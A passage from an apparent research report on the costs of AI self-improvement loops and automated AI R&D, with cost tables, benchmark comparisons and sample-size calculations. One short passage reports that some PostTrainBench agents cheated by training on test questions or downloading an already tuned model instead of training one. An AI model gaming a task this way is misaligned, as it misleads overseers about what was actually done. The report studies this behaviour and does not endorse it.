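| Main distillation runs | 16 | 360 | $1,100 |
| Tests on reasoning benchmarks | – | 380 | $1,100 |
| Tests on the games | – | 200 | $600 |
| Reported total, rounded | – | 14,000 | $42,000 |

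The listed items add up to the whole total, so the total seems to exclude the larger model's own games and the GPT-5 calls. Only four of the twelve main self-play runs used the complete new method, one for each of four small models, and the other eight were baselines.

An average self-play run took about 760 GPU-hours ($2,300), compared with about 23 GPU-hours ($68) for a distillation run. If each of the Darwin Gödel Machine's 80 candidates had needed a self-play run of this size, training alone would have cost about $182,000, eight times the cost of its main run.

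Most of the improvement came from the cheaper stage. The table shows the average score on 13 reasoning benchmarks.

| Small model | Before training | After distillation | After self-play | Gain from self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 45.5% | 62.5% | 64.9% | 2.4 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.5% | 70.3% | 73.1% | 2.8 points |
| Mistral Nemo | 43.1% | 47.9% | 48.8% | 0.9 points |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3% | 65.1% | 65.4% | 0.3 points |

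Averaged over the four models, distillation cost about $5 per point gained and self-play about $1,400. The smallest gains may not be real. Li and colleagues selected the self-play scores from several saved versions of each model, which tends to favor versions that scored well by chance. The distillation scores come from the final version.

Distillation is cheap because someone has already paid to train a stronger model that has the skill. A developer with the best available model has no stronger model to copy, so it might still have to pay for self-play or something like it.

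The return on those GPU-hours also depended heavily on the training method. A model should get credit for a win only to the extent that it did better than expected, since some games favor the player who moves first. GameSmith estimates the expected result by combining two sources:

**expected result = (K × average of K other plays of the same game + 4 × prediction from earlier games) / (K + 4)**

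The two sources count equally when there are four other plays. The older method keeps a separate running average for every version of every game, which works badly when there are hundreds of versions and the model plays each only a few times. On the same games, the older method raised Qwen3-4B's score by 0.2 points instead of 2.4 and left two of the other models slightly worse than before self-play.

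### An agent that edits the training code

A loop can also leave the base model unchanged and use it to improve the program that trains another model. In the autoresearch project, Karpathy (2026) gives an agent a simple program that trains a small language model on one GPU. The agent edits the code, trains the model for five minutes, keeps the edit only if the result improved, and repeats this overnight.

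The fixed training time makes the GPU cost easy to predict. Five minutes on an H100 costs $0.25, so an eight-hour night allows at most 96 experiments and costs $24, plus the agent's API calls. A poor idea wastes at most $0.25 of GPU time, but an idea that needs longer training to show its value will look like a failure.

The company Prime Intellect ran a similar search on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set quality as fast as possible. Its agents combined many changes, and the company then removed them one at a time to see which ones mattered. This pruning used about 5% of all runs. One of the more thorough rounds shortened the record by about 20 training steps, because some of the changes had been making the result worse. A loop that keeps every apparent improvement can therefore accumulate harmful changes, and finding them takes more runs.

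### RSI Arena: ten agents with the same budget

Autoresearch and SEAL work with very small models, but the agents in *RSI Arena* trained one of practical size. Between 29 September and 13 October 2026, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten agents, each running on a different frontier model, turn the same base model, Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, into a useful assistant. Nemotron 3.5 Lightning has about 30 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion of them for each token. It had learned to continue text but not to follow instructions or stop at the end of an answer.

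In the first stage, each agent had six days, 1,000 GPU-hours and $300 of API credit. It chose its own data, wrote the training code and could use up to 16 of the cluster's 64 GPUs at a time. Huang and colleagues tested the finished models on 20 benchmarks and in a vote where people asked a question and picked the better of two anonymous answers. In the second stage, each agent received the votes on its model and had three more days, another 500 GPU-hours and $150 to improve it.

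The whole study used about 13,000 GPU-hours and spent $5,000 on API calls and other expenses. Huang and colleagues estimate that it would have cost about $47,000 in total with rented GPUs, which implies about $3.23 per GPU-hour. The estimated totals below use that price and cover both stages. The last two columns compare each model's rating with that of Nvidia's own assistant, built from the same base model, after adjusting for the length and formatting of the answers. A model rated 100 points higher than another should win about 64% of the votes between them.

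| Agent's base model | API cost | GPU-hours | Estimated total | Gap to Nvidia's assistant, stage 1 | Gap, stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $188 | 1,516 | $5,100 | −207 | −35 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | $170 | 1,481 | $5,000 | −156 | −96 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | $117 | 1,201 | $4,000 | −69 | −83 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | $29 | 1,135 | $3,700 | −92 | −24 |
| GLM-5.3 | $67 | 1,076 | $3,500 | −70 | −61 |
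| Step 5 Preview | $83 | 1,071 | $3,500 | −160 | −62 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $405 | 894 | $3,300 | +1 | +7 |
| Kimi K3 | $77 | 959 | $3,200 | −112 | −125 |
| Grok 4.7 | $444 | 423 | $1,800 | −56 | −46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $11 | 29 | $100 | −113 | −68 |

API calls made up only about 5% of the agents' estimated total cost of $33,000, whereas they are nearly the whole cost of a scaffold loop. API credit could still limit a run. Grok 4.7 used up its credit on the fifth day of the first stage, with about 700 GPU-hours left.

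Using more GPU-hours or spending more on API calls did not lead to a better human rating. In the first stage, the rank correlation between GPU-hours and rating was −0.21, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the two rankings match. The rank correlation between API cost over both stages and the second rating was 0.27. Gemini 3.8 Flash stopped after 12 hours and 19 GPU-hours in the first stage, and people rated its model above two that had each used about 1,000 GPU-hours.

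This doesn't show that compute is useless. With only ten agents, chance remains a plausible explanation for any correlation weaker than about 0.65 in either direction. The agents also ran on different models and chose how much compute to use, so capable agents that needed little and weak ones that wasted a lot could hide any benefit. A better test would run the same agent several times at each of several budgets, but each agent here ran only once.

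The records do suggest why extra GPU-hours helped so little. Only 73% of the first-stage jobs finished normally. Agents lost hours to memory errors, and one of Kimi K3's jobs waited almost 31 hours for free GPUs. GPT-6 Astra reported that the jobs that produced its first-stage model took 8.7 GPU-hours, though Huang and colleagues didn't check its description in full. The agent used 761 GPU-hours in that stage, so the final training was about 1% of its R&D compute. It spent about half of its GPU time on attempts to train all of the model's weights, but submitted none of those attempts. Testing could also take more GPU time than training. By MiMo-V2.6-Pro's own account, its second stage took about 55 GPU-hours of training and 175 of evaluation.

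GPT-6 Astra's model was the strongest. On the 12 benchmarks where Nvidia's assistant was well ahead of the base model, GPT-6 Astra's model closed a median of 76% of the gap in the first stage and 87% by the end of the second. People rated it about level with Nvidia's assistant, but only after the adjustment for style and with the assistant's reasoning mode turned off.

Some of the later gains in human ratings came from longer answers. The model trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gained 172 points on Nvidia's assistant as its median answer grew from 61 to 508 tokens, but its benchmark progress rose by only 4 points. The instructions also didn't mention safety, and three of the first-stage models gave more harmful help than the untrained base model. Fixing that would add to the cost. The agents trained a smaller, separate model rather than the ones they ran on, so the loop isn't closed.

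### When a small model stands in for a large one

All of these experiments are affordable because they use a proxy, a cheap substitute for the training that a developer ultimately cares about:

- **A smaller model.** SEAL's puzzle experiment used 1 billion parameters, and GameSmith's student models have between 4 and 12 billion.
- **A shorter run.** Autoresearch's five minutes use about 1/290 of the GPU time of Karpathy's 3.04-hour run on eight chips.
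- **Fine-tuning in place of pretraining.** RSI Arena starts from a base model whose initial training on a huge body of text Nvidia had already paid for. PostTrainBench, an earlier test of agents that Huang and colleagues describe, goes further and allows ten hours on one GPU, or about $30 at the H100 price.

Each substitution also narrows what a loop can discover. A loop that only fine-tunes can't find a better architecture or a better way to pretrain, and a five-minute run favors changes that help early in training. A proxy task can also be easy to cheat on. Some PostTrainBench agents trained on the test questions or downloaded an already tuned model instead of training one.

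If a gain on the small model doesn't carry over to the larger one, the developer loses the cost of the search and of the larger run that exposed the failure. Suppose autoresearch tries 100 changes for $25 and keeps five. Testing each of the five in a full-size run, about two hours on eight H100s, costs about $48, or $240 in all. If two of the five also improve the full-size model, a number invented for this example, each real improvement has cost about $130, roughly 90% of it for the larger runs. Testing all 100 changes at full size would have cost $4,800. The cost of confirming a change grows with the size of the target model, while the cost of the search stays the same. The developer would also miss changes that help only large models, because those changes would fail on the small one.

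Only one figure directly measures how well improvements found on small models transfer to a larger one within the same project. Apidog's *train your own chatgpt*, a guide on a software company's blog, reports that autoresearch found improvements on 12-layer models and that Karpathy's project then applied them to a 24-layer model. The time needed to match the quality of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, fell about 18%, from 2.02 to 1.65 hours. On eight H100s, that saves about $9 per run, so a $24 night of searching would pay for itself after three runs, not counting API calls and confirmation runs. Just before that, two human contributors had cut the time by 27%, from 2.76 to 2.02 hours, by switching datasets.

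The transfer is real, but the two models are similar. The larger one has only twice as many layers, uses nearly the same code and still costs less than $50 to train.

GameSmith offers indirect evidence because it applied one recipe to several models. Distillation added about as much to Qwen3-4B (17.0 points) as to Qwen3-8B (16.8), but much less to models from other families, with gains of 4.8 points for Mistral Nemo and 10.8 for GLM-4-9B. The best training data also changed with the model. Compared with ordinary reasoning problems, the synthetic games gave a result 1.7 points higher on Qwen3-4B but 5.8 points lower on Mistral Nemo. A developer who chose the data by testing on the cheaper Qwen3-4B would have chosen wrongly for Mistral Nemo.

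Anthropic tested an agent-found method in the production training of Claude Sonnet 4, and it brought no measurable gain. This was the test closest to a frontier developer's own situation, but one method isn't enough to settle whether such methods help in production. Testing more of them would mean paying for production-scale training each time.

METR, which measures what AI agents can do, lists autoresearch's speedups among anecdotes of AI contributions to research (METR, 2026). It suggests following progress on public challenges such as the NanoGPT speedrun, where researchers can compare agents with people over time. That would better measure how much agents contribute, but the speedrun also trains a small model, so it wouldn't show whether the improvements hold at frontier scale.

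## Comparison with the cost of training frontier models

RSI Arena has the largest published total among these experiments, about $47,000, while training one frontier model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The gap is larger if the comparison counts all of the developer's R&D compute, including experiments and failed runs, rather than only the final training run that produces the released model.

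### What a final training run costs

Frontier developers rarely publish how much computation they used to train a model, so researchers estimate it from the number of chips and how long they ran. For GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data suggesting that about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips ran for 90 to 100 days, or 54 to 60 million chip-hours. An A100 can perform at most about 3.1 × 10¹⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP) a second. If the chips averaged a third of that, the run used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is also Epoch AI's estimate. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million.

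Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, was about 25 times larger, at roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI also estimates that the run took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million. It calculated the cost in two ways, from rental prices of $1.90 to $2.20 an hour and from the depreciation of purchased chips plus electricity. The two results are similar, but both depend on the estimate of 246 million hours, which is based on vague public statements by xAI. At a wider price range of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour, the same hours would cost $370 million to $740 million.

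Epoch AI had better evidence about the chips used to train OpenAI's GPT-4.5 than about the FLOP. It assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, 90 to 165 days and $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. Multiplying the three low values gives $130 million, and multiplying the three high ones gives $1.2 billion. Values near the middle of each range give $400 million to $500 million. The three inputs are unlikely to all be extreme at once, so the true uncertainty is narrower than that ninefold range, but still large.

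The Chinese company DeepSeek has been more open. It disclosed in its technical report on DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) that training took 2.788 million hours on H800 chips, a version of the H100 with slower connections. At $2 an hour, that came to $5.576 million. DeepSeek wrote that this figure left out earlier research and experiments, though people often quote it as the cost of developing V3. In 2025 the company reported that the further training that turned V3 into its reasoning model R1 cost $294,000.

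Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run in July 2026, so any figure for a 2026 run is an extrapolation. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four to six. One more year of that growth after Grok 4 gives a run of 2 to 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which would cost $2 billion to $3 billion at Grok 4's cost per FLOP, or less on cheaper chips. Developers don't always follow the trend. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final run than for GPT-4.5's, although Epoch AI expected OpenAI's next flagship model to use more.

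### Final runs are a small part of R&D compute

Before a final run, a developer pays for experiments at various scales, for generating training data and for models that it never releases. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates the share at three companies. Two of them, MiniMax and Z.ai, are Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange.

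| Company and period of spending | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |

To price most of the final runs, Denain and Wu took estimates of each model's FLOP and converted them to dollars:

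**cost = FLOP / (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour**

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that the program achieves. They assumed 15% to 35% for most training and 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning, where the model spends much of its time generating answers to learn from. They used a price of $1.50 to $3.00. They then repeated the calculation with 50,000 random draws from ranges like these to see how much the result could change.

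Each row of the table has a weakness. OpenAI's $5 billion comes from reports of documents that it showed investors in September 2024, before the year was over. That figure includes $2 billion for research, which Epoch AI inferred by assuming that OpenAI spreads such costs over two years. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2%. Z.ai's total covers only fees to outside computing providers, so its actual R&D spending may be higher and the final runs' share lower.

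The shares also measure dollars rather than FLOP. Chips used for research sit idle more often, between jobs or after a crash, so final runs probably account for a larger share of FLOP than of spending.

Looking only at final training runs can make a developer's compute spending appear to fall when it is rising. OpenAI's final run for GPT-5 was smaller than the one for GPT-4.5, but its R&D compute spending was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

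These budgets can be used to check the extrapolation for 2026. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute that year, and in 2025 about half of its compute went to R&D, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). If that split holds and a tenth of the R&D half goes to final runs, all of OpenAI's final runs in 2026 would cost about $2.5 billion. Anthropic's compute cost $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, of which at least $5.93 billion went to training, research and internal use, as estimated from its stock-market filing in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). If a tenth of that also went to final runs, they cost about $600 million over the six months. A single 2026 run could therefore cost $2 billion to $3 billion, but that looks like the upper end, and several hundred million dollars is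 equally plausible.

R&D compute is a fairer comparison for a research loop than the final training run, because a loop spends most of its money on trial and error, as a developer does before the final run. GPT-6 Astra's agent in RSI Arena is a small-scale example, since it used about 1% of its GPU-hours for final training. The final run is still a useful, familiar measure of scale, and it is usually what people mean when they discuss legal compute thresholds.

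### Converting $22,000 into FLOP

To compare the Darwin Gödel Machine's $22,000 bill with a training run in FLOP, one can ask how much training the same money would buy on rented chips. A price of $2.50 per H100-hour lies within the range that Denain and Wu use. Assume also that the program achieves 40% of the H100's peak of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, or 4 × 10¹⁴. Then:

- $22,000 / $2.50 = 8,800 GPU-hours
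- 8,800 × 3,600 = 31.7 million GPU-seconds
- 31.7 million × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 1.3 × 10²² FLOP

That is roughly 1/39,000 of the estimate for Grok 4. The assumed 40% utilisation is a little optimistic by Denain and Wu's standards. With their ranges for price and utilisation, the same money buys between 4 × 10²¹ and 1.8 × 10²² FLOP, or between 1/128,000 and 1/27,000 of the Grok 4 estimate.

Dividing the dollar costs directly gives a smaller ratio, about 22,000 ($490 million to $22,000). The two ratios differ because Epoch AI's figures for Grok 4 imply a price of about $2 an hour and an average speed of 5.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second for each H100, well above the 4 × 10¹⁴ assumed here. If Grok 4's chips ran more slowly than that, its estimated FLOP total would be too high. A factor of two is therefore within the method's error.

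The FLOP figures for the Darwin Gödel Machine estimate how much computation its spending could have bought. Nobody measured the run's actual computation, which was probably smaller because API prices have to cover more than chips. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic spent about 88 cents on serving customers for each dollar of revenue in the first half of 2025, around the time the Darwin Gödel Machine paper appeared, and 15 cents a year later. At those rates, $22,000 of API calls would have paid for about $19,000 of computing in 2025 and $3,200 in 2026. Generating answers also tends to use less of a chip's peak speed than training does. If utilisation was 5% to 20%, the FLOP estimate falls by a further factor of two to eight.

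Comparing dollars avoids some of these problems. The last column below divides each cost by $22,000.

| Spending | Cost | Equivalent number of Darwin Gödel Machine runs |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, final run | $5.6 million | 250 |
| Z.ai, one year of R&D compute | $216 million | 9,800 |
| Grok 4, final run | $490 million | 22,000 |
| OpenAI, R&D compute in 2024 | $5 billion | 230,000 |
| Anthropic, training, research and internal use, first half of 2026 | at least $5.93 billion | 270,000 |

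Even the $42,000 for the main run and its two baselines is only one part in 119,000 of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024.

Epoch AI's median estimate is that OpenAI had access to computing power equal to about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. If it were all devoted to one job, it would deliver 8,800 GPU-hours in about 18 seconds and the 246 million used to train Grok 4 in about six days.

### Does a loop inherit the cost of its base model?

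The Darwin Gödel Machine could cost $22,000 only because Anthropic had already trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One objection is that the experiment's true cost includes training the base model, which would remove most of the cost gap between self-improvement loops and frontier training. This objection has some force, because the Self-Taught Optimizer and the Huxley-Gödel Machine both did better with a stronger base model.

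Whether to count the cost of training the underlying model depends on whose costs are being measured. For the person running the self-improvement loop, someone else has already paid for the training, and it affects the bill only through the price per token.

Training the model was a real expense for society, but the Darwin Gödel Machine didn't cause it. Anthropic trained the model for all of its customers and would have done so without the experiment. The additional cost to society of one run is the chips and electricity used to answer its calls, plus whatever else those chips could have done in the meantime. Charging the full training cost to every experiment would also count it many times, so a thousand experiments on one $490 million model would appear to have cost $490 billion.

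A compromise is to give each user a share of the developer's R&D compute in proportion to what they spend. The figures from Tom's Hardware allow a rough calculation for Anthropic:

| For $22,000 of API calls | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing used to serve the calls | $19,000 | $3,200 |
| Share of training, research and internal compute | $23,000 | $8,000 |
| Total | $42,000 | $11,200 |

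At 2025 rates, the run would have cost society almost twice what the researchers paid, with Anthropic's investors covering the difference. At 2026 rates, it would have cost about half what they paid. The calculation is crude because most R&D compute in a given period goes into later models, the research figures are minimums, and salaries are left out. But a proportional share changes the cost by a factor of about two, far less than the factor of thousands in the objection.

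The full training cost belongs in the comparison for a group that has no access to anyone else's model. It also belongs there if a self-improvement loop is supposed to train its own next base model at the frontier, because each generation would incur that cost again.

### Agents inside the laboratories

The companies that train frontier models also use agents in their research, on a far larger scale than the published experiments. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers report how much of their AI research AI performs, how well people oversee the agents, and how they allocate their compute. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal research and engineering platform at any one time, according to CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*.

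Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development that month. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* uses "leads" to mean that the AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. None of the work Anthropic measured was fully autonomous.

The cost can't be calculated from these figures. The 26% is a share of the work, which Anthropic judged from Slack messages and other internal records, so multiplying it by the research budget would not give the cost. The number of agents isn't enough either, because spending per agent varies widely. For example, 30,000 agents running continuously would cost about $86 million a month at $4 an hour each, the rate for API calls in Anthropic's study of alignment faults. At the $22 an hour from its earlier weak-to-strong study, which included model training, they would cost about $475 million. Both rates come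 from small experiments, and the real figure could lie outside that range.

Anthropic's compute allocation implies an upper limit on the share used by AI agents. In a sample week in July 2026, about 6% of its compute for AI research went to safety work, compared with about 12% of the compute for research that AI itself carried out. If the AI-driven research is part of the same total, it can't have used more than about half of the compute, because otherwise its safety work alone would have exceeded 6% of the total. The true share could be far lower.

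Anthropic valued its internal use of Claude, at the prices customers pay, in an amended stock-market filing. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports that this value first exceeded monthly personnel expenses, excluding pay in shares, in April 2026. The value grew more than 250-fold between January and September, or about a doubling every month if growth was steady.

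At the 15 cents per dollar above, serving those tokens would cost Anthropic much less than the value it reports. But Anthropic says customers want more compute than it has, so a token used internally may displace one it could have sold. In that case, the customer price is a reasonable measure of what Anthropic gives up.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives more detailed figures. By mid-August, the median member of OpenAI's research organisation was using more than $600 of model input and output a day at API prices, and the 90th percentile was above $7,000. Agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every eight-hour day of human work. The Darwin Gödel Machine's $22,000 would cover 37 days of the median member's use, or about three days at the 90th percentile. A self-improvement run that is a major expense for a university group would be a very small part of OpenAI's research budget.

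These numbers still aren't enough to work out the total. OpenAI doesn't give the size of its research organisation, and multiplying the median by headcount would underestimate the total because the heaviest users spend so much more than the median. The $600 also excludes GPU time for experiments that agents help to launch, and experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August.

Agents' experiments may also add little to a laboratory's bill in the short run, because the laboratory has already paid for or reserved most of its chips. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model on 7 August 2026, the number of GPUs allocated to reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59.2% in the following week. Other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. An extra experiment on a busy cluster therefore mainly displaces other experiments.

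Neither company describes a loop that runs from proposal to result without people. At OpenAI, people set the priorities, and over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. A full account of the cost would include that labour. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking the capital share of AI R&D spending, which is the share spent on things such as computing rather than on people. Anthropic's comparison of Claude use with personnel expenses comes close to this measure, but it values the computing at customer prices.

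Evidence on automated AI research comes almost entirely from voluntary and patchy company releases, according to *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Stock-market filings, which companies must make when they go public, are beginning to fill part of the gap. Anthropic's amended filing of 10 November 2026 lists $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). But Anthropic runs all its work on one shared pool of compute and doesn't disclose how it divides this between training, research and customers.

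## How the cost of a run changes over time

A published run gets cheaper to repeat every year, mainly because the price of any given level of model ability keeps falling, which lowers the cost per task. Improving on the newest result tends to get more expensive. In the run-cost formula, harder tasks raise the cost per task, smaller gains raise the number of tasks needed to evaluate each candidate, and the number of candidates rises because fewer turn out to be useful.

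### The price of a given ability

In *The plunging price of thought*, published by Epoch AI, Roodman (2026) estimates that the cost of a fixed level of performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. The estimate tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games.

In the usual example, the cost fell about 80-fold a year, six times the average rate. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, reports that OpenAI's o3 cost about $0.30 a question to score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, in January 2025. By mid-2026, GPT-5.6 Luna reached about the same score for $0.0004 a question, roughly 725 times less. The drop is so steep partly because the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls fastest when that level is new. According to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper,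 but human thought remains priceless*, the cost falls by about 66% a quarter at first (75-fold a year) and by 32% a quarter after two years (under fivefold a year).

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates the cost of running each model on a benchmark by multiplying the tokens it used by the lowest price available at the time. From April 2024 to November 2025, the cost of reaching a given score fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7-fold a year on competition mathematics. The paper estimates a 4.7-fold annual fall for SWE-bench Verified, which most of the coding loops use, but from only 13 data points, and the 90% confidence interval runs from a 32-fold fall to a rise of almost 50%.

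Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much slower decline. Zhu built a capability scale from 4,605 benchmark scores and matched it to list prices to estimate how the price per token changed at constant capability. That price fell by about 40% a year, or 1.7-fold, from January 2025 to July 2026. Individual models hardly got cheaper. The decline came in steps, when better models were released at prices close to those of the models they surpassed, and the price did not fall from January to July 2026.

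| Estimate | What it follows | Change per year |
|---|---|---|
| Roodman | Cheapest way to reach a given score, five benchmarks | 13-fold fall |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of a given score on SWE-bench Verified | 4.7-fold fall |
| Zhu | List price per token at constant capability, all models | 1.7-fold fall |
| Zhu | List price per token of the same model | about 7% fall |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of running the model with the record score | 3- to 18-fold rise |

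The estimates differ mainly because they describe different buyers. Roodman's assumes a buyer who switches to the cheapest suitable model as soon as it appears and picks the cheapest reasoning setting. Zhu's covers the whole market, including models that few careful buyers would choose. When Gundlach and colleagues included every model on GPQA Diamond, rather than only those that offered a better score or a lower price than earlier ones, the annual fall shrank from 5.3-fold to 3.8-fold.

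The price per token also differs from the price of a finished task, because models vary in how many tokens they use. Zhu tried to measure the cost per completed task but withdrew a result from an earlier version. The token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which Zhu had to apply to every earlier month, and all twelve of the resulting confidence intervals include zero. The data cover only 14 of the 87 models on the frontier that Roodman tracked, too few to confirm or refute the 13-fold figure.

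Some of the measured decline in cost may also come from models training on the test questions. A cheap model that has done so scores higher than it should, which makes capability look cheaper than it is. When Zhu removed six suspect benchmarks from the scale, the ranking of models barely changed, but the annual decline under the main method shrank from 1.7-fold to about 1.4-fold.

The cost of the best available performance has meanwhile gone up, because tokens per task can grow faster than the price per token falls. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, the price per token falls tenfold but a task uses 100 times as many tokens, so it costs ten times as much. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that reinforcement learning, which trains models by trial and reward, unlocks new tasks largely by teaching models to make good use of longer outputs. Epoch AI's reply to Ord, *How persistent is the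 inference cost burden*, agrees and adds that harder tasks often need more steps in any case.

Redwood Research, an AI safety group, disputes that AI labour will therefore become unaffordable. It argues that costs have risen because tasks have got longer. It estimates that having a frontier model attempt the longest tasks it can complete with a 50% success rate costs about 3% as much as paying a person to do them, a share that hasn't grown.

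The cost of a self-improvement loop rises as tasks get longer, even if an agent's cost stays at 3% of a person's. Suppose, for illustration, that a person costs $100 an hour. An agent's attempt then costs $3 for a one-hour task and $30 for a ten-hour task, so testing one candidate on 60 tasks goes from $180 to $1,800. The longer tasks still cost much less than human labour would, but nobody would have paid people to do them, because they exist only to test the agent.

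### The same 60 tasks, one model generation later

Zhang and colleagues priced a 60-task test for the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) in 2025, and Weng and colleagues priced the same kind of test for Group-Evolving Agents (GEA) in 2026.

| System | Model taking the tests | 60 SWE-bench tasks | Cost per task | 60 Polyglot tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGM | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $350 | $5.83 | – |
| DGM | o3-mini | – | – | $5 |
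| GEA | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $370 | $6.17 | $60 |
| GEA | Claude Haiku 4.5 | $120 | $2.00 | $20 |

A group that moved from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Sonnet 4.5 got a better model for about the same cost per SWE-bench task, since Anthropic charged the same list price per token for both. Zhu found this pattern across the market.

The saving came from moving to a smaller model. Haiku 4.5's list price is a third of Sonnet 4.5's, and Haiku also cost about a third as much on both benchmarks, so the two models probably used similar numbers of tokens, unless Weng and colleagues scaled one estimate from the other. Haiku may also have matched the older Sonnet, since the starting agents in both studies scored 20.0% on SWE-bench and Haiku ran the early iterations of GEA. If Haiku also produced that starting score, the same result cost $120 instead of $350, a 2.9-fold fall between models released about a year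 apart. That fall is within the wide interval that Gundlach and colleagues give for SWE-bench.

This comparison is less exact because the agents differ in design. The DGM started with two simple tools and could only overwrite whole files, while GEA's best agent had gained 9,663 lines of code, including better tools for searching and editing. Editing a few lines uses fewer tokens than rewriting a file, but making several attempts at a task uses more, and the DGM's better agents did cost more to run. Neither paper makes clear which version of its agent the 60-task price describes. If the $350 was for the simple starting agent and the $370 was for an evolved one, the cost of identical work fell by more than the table suggests.

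On Polyglot, by contrast, the cost of 60 tasks rose from $5 to $60. The DGM had used o3-mini, while GEA used Sonnet 4.5, a better and more expensive model, even though cheaper ones were available. The best agent's score rose from 30.7% to 88.3%, but the cost per solved task still rose about fourfold, from $0.27 to $1.13.

### Why smaller gains cost more to detect

Luck affects every score, so a loop can only detect an improvement that is larger than the random variation. A standard calculation gives the number of tasks needed. Suppose two agents each attempt n tasks, both solve about half, and the new one is better by δ.

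1. Each attempt scores 0 or 1. With a 50% success rate, its variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.
2. An agent's average over n tasks has a variance of 0.25/n. The difference between two agents' averages has twice that, so its standard error is √(0.5/n).
3. With the usual 5% two-sided threshold, the observed difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors. To clear that threshold 80% of the time (80% "power"), the true gain must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in total.
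4. Setting δ = 2.80 × √(0.5/n) and solving for n gives

**n = 2.80² × 0.5 / δ² ≈ 3.92 / δ²**

Halving the gain therefore quadruples the number of tasks. The table prices them at the DGM's $5.83 a task and at Haiku's $2.00.

| Gain to detect | Tasks per agent | Cost at $5.83 | Cost at $2.00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 points | 44 | $260 | $90 |
| 10 points | 390 | $2,300 | $780 |
| 5 points | 1,570 | $9,100 | $3,100 |
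| 1 point | 39,200 | $229,000 | $78,000 |

These costs are per agent, so comparing two agents costs twice as much unless the old one already has enough results. Haiku's lower price would offset the added cost of detecting a gain of about 18 points instead of 30, but not a smaller gain.

The same formula gives the smallest gain that a test of a given size can reliably detect. This is about 26 points with 60 tasks per agent, 14 with 200, and 9 with all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The DGM's 30-point gain is larger than all three. The Huxley-Gödel Machine led the DGM by two tasks in 60, and confirming a lead of that size would take about 3,500 tasks per agent.

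A loop doesn't have to meet this standard for every candidate, because an archive lets it keep a doubtful change and test its descendants later. The standard matters more when researchers claim that the final agent or the method is better.

Paired tests reduce the number of tasks. If both agents attempt the same tasks, the ones that both solve or both fail say nothing about which is better, and differences in difficulty between tasks cancel out. Let d be the share of tasks on which exactly one of the two succeeds. Then

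**n ≈ 7.85 × (d − δ²) / δ²**

Two unrelated agents that each solve half of the tasks get different results on half of them, which leaves the estimate almost unchanged. A modified agent's results are usually closer to its parent's. If the two differ on 20% of tasks, detecting a 5-point gain takes about 620 tasks and costs $3,600 per agent instead of $9,100. The saving is limited because language models are random, so even two runs of the same agent differ on some tasks.

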